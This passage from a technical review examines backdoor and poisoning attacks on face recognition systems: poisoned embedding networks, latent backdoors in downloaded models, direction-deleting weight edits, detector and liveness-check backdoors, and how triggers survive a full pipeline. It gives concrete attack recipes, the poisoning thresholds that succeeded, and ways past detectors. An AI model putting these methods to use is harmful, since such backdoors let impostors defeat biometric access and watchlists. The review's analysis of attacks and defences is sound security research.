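Voth and colleagues found that the older, classification-based attacks don't produce this effect reliably. They introduced Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss to plant backdoors in open-set recognisers, and tested it with physical and digital triggers. Dane (2023), a member of the team, had described the idea in a bachelor's thesis. One part of the loss trains the network to behave normally when there is no trigger, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when there is one. The loss resembles the pair of sums at the start of this section, but the attacker designs the malicious part and so has to control the training.

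Le Roux and colleagues tested whether poisoned data could plant a trigger without a special loss function. They started with five clean embedding networks of different designs, trained on the public dataset MS1MV2. They then trained the networks further on a version of the dataset in which 5% of the photos carried a trigger and were labelled as one target identity. Two networks used the standard ArcFace loss, two used standard CosFace and one used standard SphereFace.

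The attack worked on all five networks. Triggered photos of different people matched in 100% of comparisons on all seven test sets, whether the trigger was a small patch of random colours in the corner or a faint wave across the whole face. Recognition of ordinary faces changed little. With the patch backdoor, for instance, a compact network called MobileFaceNet wrongly rejected 8.5% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, up from 7.3%. At 1 in 10,000, the increase was larger, from 15.3% to 20.1%, but two of the other networks changed by much less and a third improved.

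The two studies seem to contradict each other, but their experiments differ in ways that matter.

| | Voth and colleagues (older attacks) | Le Roux and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training task | 5 to 100 | Tens of thousands |
| Ordinary recognition afterwards | Poor | Close to the clean network |
| What the attack measure tests | How well the network links the trigger to the target identity | Whether two triggered strangers match |
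| Threshold | Several fixed false match rates, down to 1 in 10,000 | An average over the test sets |

The most important difference seems to be the number of people in the training data. A network can tell 5 or 100 people apart by crude features, such as hair or face shape, that won't distinguish millions of strangers. In Voth and colleagues' test with digital sunglasses, the ArcFace network wrongly rejected 97.5% of genuine pairs after training on 5 people and 59.1% after training on 100, both at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The errors generally fell as the number of people grew, though unevenly. Le Roux and colleagues continued training on the full dataset, so their networks still had to distinguish tens of thousands of people while learning the trigger.

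The same difference could also explain the weaker backdoors. The network has to respond to the trigger on faces it has never seen, and a handful of people gives it few examples from which to learn that the face matters little. An All-to-One attacker also only needs triggered faces to resemble each other, which may be easier than linking the trigger to a target identity.

Different thresholds may explain part of the gap. Voth and colleagues report errors at strict false match rates, which make any attack harder. Le Roux and colleagues do not show whether their 100% figure would hold at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, so the results aren't directly comparable. The figure probably would not fall sharply, since the patch produces almost no matches in a clean network.

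Neither group repeated the other's experiment, so this explanation is untested. A useful test would poison the same dataset at the same rate and change only the number of people. For now, Voth and colleagues seem to have shown that small poisoned classifiers do not produce an open-set backdoor, and Le Roux and colleagues seem to have found a way to create one using only poisoned data.

All the main experiments began with a network already trained on clean data, which is odd for a data-only attack because a trainer who unknowingly downloads a poisoned dataset might well train from scratch. While developing a defence, Le Roux and colleagues also trained networks from scratch and found that triggered faces typically began to match sooner than ordinary identities, so a clean starting point doesn't seem essential.

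### Correct labels and open-set recognisers

Their claim that poisoning is enough holds when the poisoned images have false labels, but the evidence is much weaker when the labels are correct. The table gives the lowest and highest All-to-One success rates across the seven test sets.

| Network | Patch, false labels | Patch, correct labels | Wave, false labels | Wave, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
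| GhostFaceNetV2 | 100% | 0.5–7.3% | 100% | 9.4–33.9% |
| MobileFaceNet | 100% | 0.1–3.5% | 100% | 24.9–61.9% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.1–2.5% | 100% | 6.0–22.8% |
| RobFaceNet | 100% | 0.3–6.0% | 100% | 44.1–83.8% |

The fifth network, IRSE50, also reached 100% with false labels, but the version with the patch and correct labels never learned to recognise ordinary faces properly.

With correct labels, the patch had essentially no effect. The few matches were most frequent on the test sets where the networks also make the most mistakes with clean faces, so they are probably ordinary false matches.

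The wave looks more promising for the attacker, though much of its success may be unrelated to poisoning. In complete-system tests, a clean MobileFaceNet matched different people in about 90% of comparisons when both faces carried the wave. Those tests used different pictures (photos of photos and replays), so the two experiments' figures aren't interchangeable, but the four networks in the table rank in the same order in both, from RobFaceNet as the most susceptible to ResNet50 as the least. A wave over the whole face may simply hide the features that distinguish people.

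A similar caveat applies to a patterned mask, which reached 100% on MobileFaceNet with correct labels, because masks of this kind already make strangers match on a clean network. Only the small patch gives a clear comparison between a clean and a poisoned network, and false labels made the difference in that comparison.

These results don't show that correct labels can never work, because the two attacks also differed enormously in scale. MS1MV2 is usually listed as having about 5.8 million photos of some 85,000 people, so a 5% rate means about 290,000 poisoned photos. The average person in the dataset has about 68 photos. If the clean-label rate of 30% refers to one person's photos, the attacker altered only about 20, far fewer than the number at which even false labels stopped working.

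### How few poisoned photos are enough?

Le Roux and colleagues looked for that point by lowering the poisoning rate step by step and measuring the All-to-One success rate each time. They used MobileFaceNet, the patch and false labels. The network processed its training data in batches of 1,024 photos, so a rate of 0.0005 means an average of $1{,}024 \times 0.0005 \approx 0.5$ poisoned photos per batch.

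| Poisoning rate | Poisoned photos per batch | Poisoned photos in total, if the dataset has 5.8 million | Success rate over seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | 290,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 58,000 | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 29,000 | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 5,800 | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 2,900 | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 580 | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack's success rate stays near 100% when the number of poisoned photos is cut by a factor of 100, but the attack stops working when the number is cut by another factor of 5. Success is slightly higher at a poisoning rate of 0.0005 than at 0.001, but this small difference could easily be chance, because there is only one figure for each combination of rate and test set.

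Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the network, which adjusts its weights after every batch, forgets what it has begun to learn about the trigger if too many batches pass without a poisoned photo. If poisoned photos fall into batches at random, about 40% of batches contain at least one at a poisoning rate of 0.0005, but only about 10% do at 0.0001. The attack evidently works even when many batches contain no poisoned photo.

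Forgetting is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a simpler explanation, that 580 examples are too few. Changing the batch size while keeping the number of poisoned photos constant would help to tell them apart. If forgetting is the cause, larger batches might let an attacker succeed at a poisoning rate that failed here, whereas batch size would make no difference if the total number of poisoned photos is what matters.

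Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of about 0.00008, slightly below the rate that failed here, and with less than a tenth as many poisoned photos. It isn't surprising that their attack needed less poisoned data, because it only had to make a classifier choose one existing label, while the patch had to make strangers' faces match. But the two experiments also used different networks, triggers and training schedules, and these results don't show how much each difference contributed.

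The insider who adds 50 photos now seems to pose little threat to an open-set system. The smallest successful attack in this series needed about 2,900 falsely labelled photos, all under the same name. This is more than 40 times the average for one person in the dataset, so counting the photos under each name would expose it. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the target would have 290,000 photos, an implausible number even for most celebrities. Le Roux and colleagues' advice to limit the number of photos per person follows from this. A limit of 500, for example, would leave the attacker with fewer photos under one name than the 580 used in a failed attack.

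However, the results cover only one network and one opaque patch. An attacker might need fewer photos with a different trigger, or by choosing the photos as carefully as *Wicked Oddities* recommends.

### Why a Master Face is harder to plant

Le Roux and colleagues also tried to plant a Master Face, which needs no accomplice. In one version, they added the trigger to photos of many people and shuffled the names at random. In the other, they left the names alone and added a term to the training loss that penalises the distance between triggered and clean embeddings:

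$$L = L_{\text{face}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\big\|e_i^{\text{clean}} - e_j^{\text{triggered}}\big\|$$

Here $L_{\text{face}}$ is the ordinary margin loss, $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of clean and triggered embeddings, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. This version requires the attacker to control training.

Neither version worked well. When the networks were tested on their own, the success rate never exceeded 15.2% and was mostly far lower. Even the 15.2% overstates the attack's effect, because it comes from one of the harder test sets, where ordinary false matches are also more common. The highest rates tended to come from networks that had learned ordinary recognition less well, and an operator would reject a network that mistakes one person for another even without the attack.

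The geometric limit explained earlier constrains the penalty, since one embedding can't be close to many others that are far apart from each other. The penalty also works against the margin loss, which pushes those other embeddings apart at the same time.

Shuffling the names on triggered faces also fails. When the names are random, no name is a good guess, so the network does best by placing these faces at roughly equal distances from all class vectors. With thousands of well-separated people, that puts them close to nobody. Results from MobileFaceNet and ResNet50 support this explanation. With shuffled names, their Master Face success rate was almost exactly zero, below even the rate expected from ordinary errors.

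When Le Roux and colleagues tested the shuffled-name networks for the All-to-One attack, triggered faces of different people matched in 95.5–100% of comparisons. An attacker may therefore not need to put thousands of photos under one name, and a limit on photos per person might not stop the attack. But this variant looks fragile. When the same MobileFaceNet ran as part of a complete system, the patch produced matches in only about 2% of comparisons, a drop they don't explain.

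The Master Key attack by Guo and colleagues had looked much more successful. They trained their network on VGGFace2, a public collection of face photos, and tested it on two others, LFW and YTF. The success rate was high even when they poisoned only 1% of the training data. But they attacked a *Siamese* network, which takes two faces at once and compares them with trained layers instead of a fixed formula.

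The earlier success is therefore weak evidence that a Master Face would work against cosine-based systems, which Le Roux and colleagues describe as standard. A trained comparison step could make a Master Face practical again, so it is worth checking whether a particular product has one.

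## Can a model obtained from someone else carry a hidden backdoor?

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker needed access to the training data or the training run of the deployed network. But many developers download a trained network and adapt it with their own photos. A backdoor in the downloaded network can survive this step, even if the photos are clean, because the developer usually leaves most of the network unchanged.

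### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) call the downloaded network the *teacher* and the adapted one the *student*. Suppose Anna's company wants a classifier for its staff. Its developer copies every layer of the teacher except the last, adds a new last layer with one output per employee, and continues training on staff photos, which is called *fine-tuning*. The developer normally *freezes* the early layers, keeping their weights fixed, because a company has too few photos to retrain them well. VGG-Face, the 16-layer teacher in this study, had learned from 2.6 million images. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer.

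Write the student as $g(h(x))$, where $h$ stands for the frozen layers and $g$ for the layers the company trains. Suppose an attacker has altered $h$ so that any face with the trigger produces almost the same output as Anna's face. Then

$$h(x_{\text{trigger}}) \approx h(x_{\text{Anna}}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h(x_{\text{trigger}})) \approx g(h(x_{\text{Anna}}))$$

The layers in $g$ receive nearly the same numbers for a photo of Anna and a triggered photo of Ben, so training them can't separate the two. If the company trains $g$ to recognise Anna, it also trains $g$ to label the triggered photo of Ben as Anna.

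Developers still build on other people's networks, particularly for liveness checks. *LoRA-based Adaptation Alone Is Not Enough* (Lorenz et al., 2026) kept the weights of pretrained vision models fixed and trained small additions amounting to less than 1% of them. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to 30 public models for liveness and morph detection, and *PETALface* (2024) uses it to adapt face recognition to low-resolution images. Because the additions sit inside the network and slightly change its layers' output, the argument above holds only approximately for them. Ordinary face recognition may depend less on general-purpose models. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) notes that large face datasets are easy to obtain and that such models offer less advantage when developers have plenty of faces to train on.

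### A backdoor with a piece missing

Yao and colleagues planted a *latent backdoor*, which is incomplete in the teacher. The attacker collects a few photos of the target, say Anna, and temporarily trains the teacher to recognise her. The attacker then uses optimisation to find a trigger pattern that makes other people's photos resemble hers at a chosen inner layer, and trains the network further to strengthen the resemblance. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer and publishes the network with advice on which layers to freeze.

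The published teacher model has no output for Anna, the backdoor's target, so testing it cannot show other people being misidentified as her. The backdoor starts working when a company builds its own classifier from the teacher and includes Anna among the people it recognises. The attacker does not need access to the company's data or training process.

The table shows the four biometric experiments. In the first two, the attacker's photos of the target came from the same collection as the student's training photos. In the last two, they came from elsewhere, as they would in a real attack.

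| Student network | Target photos the attacker had | Success with all of them | Success with one | Student's ordinary accuracy (all photos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 public figures | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4% with a clean teacher) |
| Irises of 520 people | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4% with a clean teacher) |
| Faces of 13 politicians | 10 | 99.8% | 90.0% | 97.1% |
| Irises of 8 volunteers | 5 | 90.8% | 77.1% | 96.2% |

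For the last experiment, eight students from the lab photographed their own irises with their phones, which gave 160 training images. The attacker's five pictures of the target were headshots from the internet, cropped to the iris. This small amount of material was enough for a network built for faces to carry the backdoor into an iris classifier.

In this attack, which Yao and colleagues call real-world, the realism comes from the photos of the target. The trigger was a computed square in the bottom right corner, covering 4% of the image, and they don't describe anyone presenting it to a camera. The 90.8% figure therefore applies to a digital trigger and a closed-set classifier with eight people. A real iris scanner's software might well crop out that corner before recognition.

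The first row of the table shows that the face classifier's error rate rose from 2.6% to 8.2% with the backdoor, although Yao and colleagues describe the students' accuracy as comparable with and without it. A company that tried both this teacher and a clean one would probably choose the clean one.

The attacker also has to guess who will be enrolled. In the politician experiment's scenario, an attacker plants backdoors for several candidates before an election and waits to see who becomes president. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets in one teacher model and fell to 60% with nine.

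Yao and colleagues tested only classifiers, but the same reasoning should apply to an open-set recogniser. If a triggered face and Anna's face look alike at an inner layer, their embeddings will be close too, so Anna's ordinary enrolment would complete the backdoor without an accomplice.

### Does more retraining remove it?

The attack depends on frozen layers, so the obvious remedy is to freeze fewer of them. Yao and colleagues put a backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers and found that retraining any earlier layer cut the attack's success rate to 0%. Retraining more layers also lowered accuracy on normal inputs, because the student model had too little training data. The other defences they tested did worse. Blurring the input cut the success rate below 20% only when accuracy had dropped below 65%, and removing little-used neurons ruined the classifier's accuracy before it stopped the attack.

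Retraining the whole network mostly defeated the latent backdoor, but a newer attack survived it. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, simulate the buyer's fine-tuning in advance and design a backdoor that appears only afterwards. However, the attacker has to anticipate the buyer's task, the tests didn't involve biometrics, and one specialised detector detected all five attacked models of the type it is built for.

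### Editing a finished network

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the network. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* describes an attacker who downloads a public face network, changes the weights of its last layer and uploads the result as a fine-tuned version. He needs only some photos of the people he has chosen. Those people don't have to wear or do anything to trigger the backdoor, because the network makes mistakes on any ordinary photo of them.

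The edit exploits the narrow cone into which a good network gathers each person's embeddings, nearly perpendicular to everyone else's. The attacker deletes one direction from this space. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, each embedding $v$ becomes

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

To hide Ben from a watchlist, the attacker deletes the direction at the centre of Ben's cone. Suppose that direction is the first entry, and two photos of Ben have the embeddings (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0). Their similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. Deleting the first entry removes what the photos have in common, leaving (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which have a similarity of 0. Other people's embeddings change very little, since a random embedding with 512 entries has on average only 1/512 of its squared length in any one direction.

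To make Ben match Anna, the attacker deletes the direction that separates them. If Anna's centre is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), the difference is (1, −1), and deleting that direction moves both to (0.5, 0.5). This also spreads out each person's photos, roughly doubling the gap between 1 and the similarity of two photos, so a similarity of 0.8 between two photos of Anna falls to about 0.6. The attacker can pull the photos together again by stretching the space along the merged direction, but too much stretching harms recognition of everyone else.

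Each of these operations is a matrix multiplication, so the attacker can fold it into the last layer without adding anything to the network. The table gives the results for FaceNet, an open-source recogniser, with accuracy measured on the LFW photo collection.

| Edit | Ordinary accuracy (99.35% before) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one person | 99.32% | 97.4% |
| Merge two people | 99.30% | 94.8% |
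| Hide ten people | 98.87% | 96.4–97.8% |
| Merge four pairs of people | 98.98% | 97.9–99.1% |

A single edit adds 3 to 5 errors per 10,000 comparisons, which no buyer would notice. Ten edits raise errors from 65 to 113 per 10,000, which a buyer might detect by carefully checking the model's accuracy against the published figure.

The success rates depend on the threshold. On a version of LFW made up of lookalikes, where the best threshold is stricter, merging two people worked in only 77.5% of comparisons, while hiding one worked in 99.5%. Tightening the threshold makes impersonation harder and hiding easier. All the test pictures were archive photos of celebrities, and the rates apply to single comparisons. If hiding worked in 97.4% of comparisons and the comparisons were independent, a camera that took 100 usable pictures of a hidden person would have about a 93% chance of producing at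 least one match. Consecutive video frames are far from independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a hidden person would still run some risk of being matched in front of many cameras.

### Hiding the trigger from noise tests

*FIDA* attacks *self-supervised* encoders, which learn from photos without identity labels, typically by giving altered copies of the same picture similar embeddings. The attacker trains a clean encoder further so that faces with a trigger, such as thickened eyebrows, get embeddings similar to those of ten reference photos from a chosen category. The buyer then freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on top of it with clean data. On one of the two encoders tested, the eyebrow trigger succeeded 99.1–99.9% of the time against race, emotion and age classifiers. Against the race classifier, drawn-on glasses succeeded 96.1% of the time and a beard 81.9%.

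Some defences add noise to a picture and check how the model's output changes. A conventional backdoor is suspiciously stable under this test, because the trigger keeps producing the target's embedding even in a noisy picture. *FIDA* adds a new term to the training loss that makes the embeddings of triggered faces change under noise. Without that term, a noise-based defence called SymND cut the attack's success rate on the race classifier from 99.7% to 1.2%, but it made no difference once the term was added.

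| Defence | What it does | Result against *FIDA* |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP, STRIP-CL, SymND | Disturb the input and look for unusual stability | Attack success unchanged |
| ASSET | Separates poisoned samples by their loss | Caught 0.08% of triggered samples |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger and flags the encoder if it is very small | Missed it, with a score of 0.11 against a cut-off of 0.10 |
| DeDe | Reconstructs the input and flags large differences | Caught nearly all triggered faces but rejected 95.7% of clean ones |
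| BARBIE | Looks for abnormal patterns in the model | Flagged every attacked encoder, and 53–57% of clean ones |
| MIMIC | Trains a replacement encoder from the suspect one | Cut success to 45–46% for race and 3–4% for emotion, with accuracy 11–14 points lower |

The claim that the attack evades defences is convincing for the noise-based ones, which it was designed to beat, but weaker for the others. DECREE narrowly missed the backdoor, and would have detected it with a slightly different cut-off. DeDe and BARBIE did respond to the backdoor, but with too many false alarms to be usable. With false alarms limited to 5%, DeDe caught 31% of triggered faces.

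*FIDA* also provides little evidence about whether Ben can pass as Anna, because race, emotion and age classifiers don't verify identity. The closest experiment searched a gallery of faces. The top result belonged to the attacker's target group in 11.7% of searches with a clean encoder and 55.8% with the backdoored one. Even the clean encoder put the right person first in only 51% of searches, which is too inaccurate for controlling a door.

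The paper simulates only some effects of a camera and leaves physical tests to future work. Strong blur and JPEG compression substantially reduced the attack's success. The paper also notes that some people naturally have the eyebrows or glasses that serve as a trigger, but it does not measure how often they would activate the backdoor by accident.

### What a buyer can check

Checking the buyer's own training data doesn't help against any of the three attacks, because that data is clean. Asking for the supplier's data helps little more, because the weight edit uses no training data and a supplier could show a clean dataset while leaving out the photos later used to add a latent backdoor or *FIDA*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) discusses making the supplier prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly. The proof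 would take considerably more work than the training, and the idea doesn't easily extend to a supplier hired for its expertise.

Inspecting the weights looks more promising, but each check covers a particular kind of tampering. Deleting a direction leaves the last layer's 512 outputs with only 511 independent directions, which a standard calculation reveals. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* proposes this check and then shows how to defeat it by replacing the deleted direction with a harmless one that the layer didn't previously use. A buyer who has the original public network could still compare the two files. Neural Cleanse can't search the teacher model for a latent backdoor's trigger because the teacher has no label for the target. When Yao and colleagues ran it on the student model, it reconstructed the wrong trigger.

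Ordinary accuracy tests would catch only backdoors that noticeably raise error rates, such as the one in the face-recognition teacher model that tripled its students' errors. Tests on particular people are more useful against weight edits. A watchlist operator can compare several photos of each listed person, and someone whose own photos almost never match would stand out. This wouldn't reveal a latent backdoor or *FIDA*, because the tester doesn't have the trigger.

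Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier such that no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which it differs from the original. For two simple types of network, even someone who reads all the weights can't detect a backdoor efficiently, but those proofs don't cover the deep networks used for face recognition. The backdoor that testing can't find relies on a digital signature hidden in small, exact changes to the input. A camera would probably destroy this signature, so the result matters more for systems that accept image files than for those that photograph people at a door.

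## Does one backdoored model compromise a whole face recognition system?

The attacks so far have mostly targeted the network that makes embeddings, or a classifier used in its place. But a face recognition system also contains a detector and a liveness check, which may come from other suppliers, and a backdoor in either can lead to a false match. Whether it does depends heavily on the rest of the system. Le Roux and colleagues tested complete systems in *SoK*. With one backdoored detector, strangers with the trigger were falsely matched 93% of the time when the system used one liveness check, and about 1% of the time when it used another.

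### Two ways to corrupt a face detector

The detectors in these experiments follow the RetinaFace design, which evaluates 16,800 candidate boxes spread over an image of 640 by 640 pixels. For each box it outputs 15 numbers: four for the position and size, one confidence score for the presence of a face, and ten for the coordinates of the eyes, nose and mouth corners. The software then discards boxes with low scores and boxes that overlap with higher-scoring ones. An attacker who poisons the training data can target either the score or the coordinates.

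Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, planted both kinds of backdoor. In a *face generation attack*, the attacker pastes the trigger into a training photo and adds a false annotation that marks it as a face, with five evenly spaced landmarks. The trained detector then reports a face wherever the trigger appears. If Carl enrols while holding up the trigger, and Ben later holds up a copy, the system may compare two pictures of the trigger.

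In a *landmark shift attack*, the attacker puts the trigger on real faces and rotates their annotated landmarks by 30°. The trained detector still finds a triggered face, but reports its eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places.

Both attacks left ordinary detection almost unchanged, and their best success rates were 99.5% for false faces and 99.6% for shifted landmarks. The landmark figure is generous because any prediction closer to the rotated landmarks than to the true ones counts as a success, so a rotation of just over 15° would be enough. A variant that swapped the left eye with the left corner of the mouth succeeded 78.1% of the time.

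False faces were easier to plant than shifted landmarks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, false faces often still worked, while shifted landmarks failed in every setting except one, which reached 58.1%. At 5%, both could succeed. WIDER-Face, the photo collection used here, is usually listed as having about 12,900 training images, so 5% is about 640. That is far fewer than the 2,900 photos in the smallest successful attack on an embedding network. A limit on photos per person wouldn't help, because a detector's training data doesn't need names. The attacker must alter the annotations, which would be easiest for someone at the firm that draws the boxes around faces.

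Le Roux and colleagues suggest comparing the detector's output with that of a second, independently trained detector, which would probably expose both attacks. They also suggest geometric rules, such as requiring the eyes to be above the nose. This rule would catch the swapped eye and mouth, but a 30° rotation usually leaves the eyes above the nose. They do not report testing either idea.

### Why a tilted face can mislead the other networks

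The alignment step uses the detector's landmarks without checking them. Suppose Ben faces the camera with his head upright, but the backdoored detector places his eyes on a line tilted by 30°. Alignment rotates the image to level that line, which tilts Ben's face 30° the other way and may also leave it off-centre. The liveness check and the embedding network then receive a kind of image that was rare in their training data.

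An embedding network learns to separate people in aligned photos, but its training doesn't require it to separate them in tilted ones. If its output depends mainly on what the tilted photos have in common, different people's embeddings will be close together. The tilt then has the same effect as a trigger, although nobody has tampered with the embedding network.

Le Roux and colleagues' results support this explanation. The table shows how often five clean embedding networks matched two different people when both faces carried a small patch.

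| Embedding network | Patch, landmarks correct | Patch, landmarks shifted |
|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.6% | 35.4% |
| IRSE50 | 0.5% | 34.9% |
| MobileFaceNet | 2.9% | 83.3% |
| ResNet50 | 1.3% | 30.4% |
| RobFaceNet | 11.5% | 91.2% |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first comes from pictures of photos and replays and the second from pictures of live people, but that probably doesn't explain such large differences. The results also vary a lot between networks. ResNet50 still told about two thirds of the strangers apart when their faces were tilted, while RobFaceNet confused nearly all of them.

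These are matches between two misaligned faces. An upright photo of Carl in the database would probably not match a tilted photo of Ben, so this attack also needs an accomplice who enrols with the trigger.

### Backdoors in the liveness check

A liveness check that sorts faces into live and fake is a closed-set classifier, so the older dirty-label method works on it directly. Le Roux and colleagues added triggers to pictures of spoofs, such as printed photos and replayed videos, and labelled them as live. They tried a patch, a pair of glasses, a wave over the whole face and a computer-optimised pattern, each on two networks, AENet and MobileNetV2. When they tested these networks alone, 99.9–100% of triggered spoofs passed as live, and ordinary error rates stayed within about one percentage point of those of the clean networks.

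The same backdoors were less reliable inside a complete system. AENet accepted 97.7% of spoofs with the wave and 86.6% with the glasses, but only 43.3% with the patch and 7.0% with the optimised pattern, slightly below the 7.9% it accepted without the pattern. Le Roux and colleagues think alignment damages the pattern, which seems plausible because alignment rotates and rescales the trigger along with the face.

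*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes an attack that needs neither false labels nor a conspicuous mark. The attacker picks a spoof picture, such as a photo of Anna on a phone screen, and uses a neural network to hide its identity features in photos of live people. The attacker trains this network to keep each altered photo looking almost the same as the original while making a face recogniser place it close to the spoof picture and far from the person it shows. The photos keep their correct label, "live", so the liveness check learns to associate the hidden features with live faces. The chosen spoof picture then acts as the trigger.

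On SiW, a collection of face videos, the attack always succeeded against two liveness checks, but the attacker had to replace 50% of the live training images for one and 60% for the other. On another collection, OULU-NPU, replacing 80% gave a success rate of only 43.3%. Someone who can replace at least half of the live images more or less controls the dataset, so this attack suits a data supplier rather than an outsider who can slip in only a few photos.

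The attack slightly lowered one liveness check's average error rate, from 2.6% to 2.0%, but raised the other's from 12.7% to 19.1%, which an operator might well notice. The paper's claim that the attack hardly affects overall accuracy is therefore true only of the first check. The trigger was a picture from an existing dataset, and the paper includes no test of whether holding up a screen with Anna's photo in front of a new camera would have the same effect.

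### Following a trigger through the system

Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness checks and five embedding networks into 20 systems and tried 15 attack scenarios to measure what happens to a trigger as it passes through a complete system. They backdoored only one network at a time. They tested the systems on eight live pictures and eight spoofs of each of 256 people, and added the triggers digitally. They used the spoofs when the liveness check had the backdoor and the live pictures otherwise, which gave about 2.1 million pairs of pictures of different people in each case.

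Their *survival rate* is the attack success rate over the whole system:

$$\text{survival rate} = D \times L \times M$$

Here $D$ is the detector's average precision on triggered faces, roughly the share it finds. $L$ is the share of those faces that the liveness check accepts, and $M$ is the share of the remaining pairs of different people that match.

Take a system with a MobileNetV1 detector, AENet as the liveness check and MobileFaceNet as the embedding network. With a landmark shift backdoor in the detector and a wave as the trigger, the result is

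$$0.974 \times 0.976 \times 0.983 = 0.934$$

so 93.4% of attempts survive. With a poisoned embedding network and a patch as the trigger, it is

$$0.990 \times 0.205 \times 0.978 = 0.198$$

or 19.8%. The patch had a success rate of 100% when they tested the embedding network alone. In the full system it still worked on nearly every pair that got as far as the comparison, but the liveness check rejected about four faces in five.

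The table gives more results for this system, and the last column shows the lowest and highest survival rates across all 20. The detector rows use opaque patches, and the embedding networks in the last two rows learned from false labels.

| Backdoored network | Trigger | Found ($D$) | Accepted as live ($L$) | Strangers match ($M$) | Survival rate | All 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, shifted landmarks | Patch | 99.5% | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 0.2–32.2% |
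| Detector, shifted landmarks | Wave | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 0.7–93.9% |
| Detector, false face | Patch | 99.9% | 32.9% | 98.8% | 32.5% | 1.9–43.1% |
| Detector, false face | Wave | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 68.3–84.1% |
| Liveness check | Patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.2–8.8% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 15.0–68.0% |
| Liveness check | Wave | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 18.5–91.5% |
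| Embedding network | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 17.7–20.8% |
| Embedding network | Wave | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 34.8–78.3% |

Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a system, but the last column suggests a weaker conclusion, that it can be enough if the other networks let the trigger through. The landmark attack with the wave has a survival rate of 82–94% in the ten systems that use AENet as the liveness check, but only 0.7–1.6% in the ten that use MobileNetV2, which rejects nearly all the misaligned faces. An attacker who poisons a detector may not know which liveness check the customer will install. The false face with the wave is the most dependable attack, with a survival rate of at least 68% in every system.

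### A mislabelled column

One column of the original tables, left out above, makes no sense as labelled. It lists a "false rejection rate" of 96.0% for AENet without a backdoor, which would mean that the liveness check rejects nearly every real person. The appendix has the same problem, with the same heading for the other systems and values between 83.6% and 96.0% when all three networks are clean.

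The detector paper reports false rejection rates between 3.2% and 4.7% for seven of the same runs, and in every case the two papers' figures add up to exactly 100%. The 96.0% is therefore the share of live faces that AENet *accepts*. The survival rates aren't calculated from this column, so they are unaffected.

The corresponding column for the embedding networks seems to have a similar problem, with more serious consequences. It gives a "false rejection rate" of 99.6% for one network that, according to a note on the table, had broken down and matched everybody. Such a network wouldn't reject anyone, so the column probably shows how often each network falsely matched strangers when no trigger was present. If so, the clean networks falsely matched between 0.7% and 14% of strangers, and MobileFaceNet 3.7%.

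NIST suggested a false match rate of 0.01% for unlocking a phone. A system that wrongly matches 3.7% of strangers has a far looser threshold than most operators would accept. A stricter threshold would lower the survival rates, and would probably matter most for attacks such as misalignment, which work much better on some embedding networks than on others.

### Why the liveness check stops patches more often

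AENet accepts 96.0% of ordinary live faces, 79.4% of those with the wave trigger and 20.5% of those with the patch trigger. MobileNetV2 gives similar results for both triggers. Rejecting the faces with triggers is a mistake, because the people in the pictures are live. These rejections protect the system even though neither network is detecting a backdoor.

The likely reason is that liveness checks learn to detect signs of paper and screens, such as sharp edges and unnatural texture. An opaque square of random colours has both. The wave changes brightness gradually and is blended in at 30%, so most of the skin texture remains visible. The false-face attack partly supports this explanation, since AENet accepted 58.3% of half-transparent patches but only 32.9% of opaque ones. Le Roux and colleagues didn't test it directly.

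This is good news for operators, because an attacker can bring a patch to a door much more easily than a wave pattern that covers the whole face. The wave would require something like projected light or elaborate makeup, and these results come from images edited in software. Glasses are the exception, because they are easy to wear and survive fairly well as a trigger when the backdoor is in the liveness check.

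The protection may not hold if one supplier provides both the liveness check and the embedding network, because an attacker could then train both to respond to the same patch. Le Roux and colleagues left this combination for future work. Some real systems may also be better protected than the ones they tested, since their liveness checks were simple classifiers that judge a single picture. A phone with a depth camera would probably reject a flat printed pattern even if the detector reported a face.

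### What the survival rate leaves out

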